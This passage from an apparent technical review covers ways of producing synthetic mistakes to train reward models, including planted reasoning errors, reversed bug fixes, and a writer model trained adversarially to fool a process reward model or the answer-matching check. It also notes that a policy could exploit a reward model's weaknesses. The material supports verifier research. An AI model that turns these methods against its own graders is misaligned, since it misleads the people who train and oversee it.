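Those models still did better. On the hardest problems in one test set, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the program inserted a mistake with probability 0.5 at each opportunity. Excluding the wrong words from the loss, so that the model wouldn't learn to write them, raised the average over all the tests by only 0.2 points. Training on mistakes also didn't lead the models to make them constantly. Models trained with an insertion probability of 0.2 retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, even on long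 problems.

This contrasts with the Berkeley results of Wu and colleagues, in which models trained on rule-generated errors often failed to recognise their own mistakes. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

What models learn from planted mistakes probably depends mainly on how closely those mistakes resemble their own. Ye and colleagues planted the mistake their models made most often, which was starting to work out a quantity before knowing everything it depends on. Their problems ruled out most other mistakes because they required no everyday knowledge and used only whole numbers from 0 to 22, so one rule could cover most of the models' mistakes. Wu and colleagues needed six rules for multiplication, and even these put many errors in places where the model wouldn't have made them.

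The mistakes also differ in how hard they are to check. Checking a multiplication may be as hard as doing it, but a model can compare a step with the problem and the earlier lines to detect that the step uses a quantity that isn't available yet.

Ye and colleagues measured this ability with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state. In a model trained only on correct solutions, the probe could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. When the model had just chosen a quantity too early, however, the probe recognised the mistake only about 60% of the time. As in the Berkeley results, natural errors were harder to recognise than the average case. Letting the model try again whenever the probe flagged a mistake increased accuracy on the hardest problems by only about two points, far less than training on retracted mistakes did.

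The timing of the training also differed, because Wu and colleagues started with language models that were already pretrained. When Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and adjusted it with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, it didn't learn to correct mistakes well. Updating all the weights worked, but only with about as much data as pretraining. Reward models also start from pretrained models, but they may not face the same difficulty because they only have to detect mistakes, and the probe needed very little training to do that.

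Finally, Ye and colleagues counted correct final answers, whereas Wu and colleagues also tested directly whether a model recognised a natural error. Training on mistakes could improve final answers by teaching a model which steps to avoid, without making it better at noticing mistakes it has already made. The number of retractions doesn't show whether this happened, because an average of 0.3 per problem, though low, could account for the improvement if most retractions prevented a wrong answer.

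A developer training a reward model may need only rule-based corruption if most of the policy's failures share one describable cause and the verifier can check for that cause from the text.

### Training a model to write mistakes

Developers can train a model specifically to produce mistakes instead of prompting a general-purpose one. These training methods differ in what they reward and in how they ensure that the output is wrong.

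**Reversing real repairs.** Chen and colleagues collected 13,407 bug fixes from 688 projects and reversed them. Their model, based on Qwen3.5-9B, receives the corrected file and learns to predict the edit that would bring the bug back. The loss is the usual one for language models, the negative log-probability of each token in that edit:

loss = −Σ log P( next token of the edit | corrected file, earlier tokens of the edit )

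This loss doesn't check whether a new edit breaks anything, so Chen and colleagues run the project's tests afterwards and keep only the edits that make at least one previously passing test fail.

In a second version, the trained model describes the bug in words and another model makes the edit. The editing model's instructions present the edit as an ordinary change and don't mention that it will introduce a bug, which avoids asking that model to be wrong on purpose.

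Both versions produced believable bugs. Three engineers compared each synthetic bug with a real one from the same context and chose the one they would be more likely to see in practice. They chose the synthetic bug in 55.9% of cases for the first version and 61.2% for the second. The best result for rewritten functions was 51.8%, and requested bugs scored substantially lower.

Training also reduced repetition. Chen and colleagues generated 200 edits for each of 50 files. Of the usable edits, 88% were distinct with the first version of their trained model, compared with 62% with a prompted model. Bug types within each file were also more varied, with an entropy of 2.06 bits for the trained model and 1.22 bits for the prompted one, equivalent to about 4.2 and 2.3 equally common types. If the requested bugs in SWE-smith were similarly repetitive, that could help explain their poor training result.

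These experiments show what the bugs look like and how hard they are to repair, but not what a model learns from them. The bugs also resemble the mistakes of human programmers. A developer could apply the same method to a policy by collecting its wrong solutions, making the smallest correction to each, and training a writer model to reverse the corrections. The writer's mistakes would then be closer to the policy's own, although somebody would have to supply and check the corrections.

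**Fooling a verifier.** Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a writer and a process reward model against each other. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B. The writer receives a correct step from a MATH solution and changes it, and the process reward model judges whether the result is correct. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards:

| Changed step | Verdict | Writer's reward | Process reward model's reward |
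|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | "correct" | +1 | −1 |
| wrong | "wrong" | 0 | +1 |
| still correct | "correct" | −1 | +1 |
| still correct | "wrong" | −1 | −1 |

The writer can always earn 0 by making an obvious mistake. Suppose it considers a subtler edit that is really wrong with probability q, and that the process reward model would accept such an error with probability f. The expected reward is

q · f − (1 − q)

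This is positive only if q is greater than 1 / (1 + f). If the process reward model accepts half of such errors, the edit must be wrong more than two thirds of the time to be worth trying. The penalty therefore discourages edits that are subtle only because they may be harmless.

Juneja and colleagues train the writer and the process reward model in turn, five updates at a time. Half of the process reward model's examples are original correct steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the writer, so that the process reward model keeps catching older kinds of mistake. Each model's objective also includes a penalty for drifting far from its starting point and a term that rewards varied output. Without the variety term, a solver guided by the process reward model fell from 91.0% to 86.4% accuracy on MATH problems.

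In one problem about rolling dice, the writer's mistakes became subtler during training. At first it miscounted the odd faces. Later it misread the rules of the game, and finally it took a plain average of probabilities instead of the correct weighted one.

The weak point is the check that decides whether a changed step is wrong. To avoid relying on a language model, Juneja and colleagues compare the step with the reference solution by similarity, by the nouns and numbers it contains, and by the order of operations. These measures detect differences, but a different step can still be correct. For example, if the reference has "20% of 180 = 36" and the writer produces "0.8 × 180 = 144", the numbers and the operation no longer match. If the check calls this step wrong, a process reward model that rightly accepts it loses a point and the writer gains one. This kind of label noise is more dangerous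 in reinforcement learning than in a fixed dataset, because the writer is rewarded for producing more correct steps that the check marks as wrong.

The results suggest that the method works despite this risk. Juneja and colleagues used their process reward model to guide four solvers, each of which could try a step up to five times. They compared this model with one trained by ReST-MCTS, which explores many continuations of a solution and uses the outcomes to label the steps. The averages below weight five benchmarks equally.

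| Solver | ReST-MCTS | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.9% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.0% | 52.9% |

The average gain is 2.3 points, less than the 3.4 that Juneja and colleagues report. Part of the difference may come from how they weight the benchmarks, but one of their averages must be wrong. With Gemma-3-27B, they report an average of 72.6% for ReST-MCTS and 80.2% for another method, even though ReST-MCTS scores higher on four of the five benchmarks and less than a point lower on the fifth. They also report a gain of 5.3 points on JEEBench, a collection of problems from an Indian entrance examination, but the gain calculated from the individual scores is 3.1.

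Adversarial training beat ReST-MCTS by 3.7 to 6.4 points on OlympiadBench, but it did no better with any solver on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data. This fits the claim that a changing supply of mistakes helps a verifier with unfamiliar problems.

In a second experiment, closer to the main use of reward models, Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning with three different rewards, then measured how many problems it solved.

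| Reward used in training | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Correct final answer | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| ReST-MCTS process reward model | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarially trained process reward model | 86.8% | 58.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a high score on planted errors, because the policy could have exploited the process reward model's weaknesses but still improved. It doesn't show that adversarial errors are better than ordinary prompted ones, since the ReST-MCTS data contain no planted errors. A useful comparison would freeze the writer at the start of training and change nothing else.

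The process reward model still misses some important mistakes. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate between positive and negative. It also accepted a solution that applied Jensen's inequality to a function without the required shape. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their writer struggles to produce this kind of mistake. A larger writer might help, because in their tests enlarging the writer improved accuracy more than enlarging the process reward model did.

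One of their successes is also doubtful. A solver had to evaluate a fraction at x = 1, where the top and bottom both approach zero. It cancelled the common factor and reached the expected answer, and the process reward model rejected the cancellation as division by zero. But if the expected answer is a number, the problem must be a limit and cancelling is valid, so the process reward model may have learned to reject correct work.

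**Looking right with a wrong answer.** An answer key can replace the comparison with a reference step if the writer produces whole solutions. The developer rewards the writer with the reward model's score when the final answer is wrong, and gives it a fixed penalty when the answer is right:

writer's reward = r(x, y) if the answer is wrong, and −c if it is right

The writer then learns to produce plausible negatives, which are solutions that the reward model rates as correct but that reach a wrong answer. A valid shortcut no longer counts as a mistake, because it still leads to the right answer. The writer can instead exploit flaws in how the program compares answers, for example by writing 144 in a form that the program fails to match. Like any check on the final answer, this one suits outcome reward models better than process reward models.

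The features that the reward model overrates will shape these solutions. If it scores long answers too highly, the writer will produce long wrong answers, and training the reward model on them can correct that bias. But neither this objective nor the adversarial one rewards the writer for producing solutions like the policy's. Starting the writer from the policy and penalising it for moving far from it would help, because the penalty grows as the writer's solutions become less likely under the policy.
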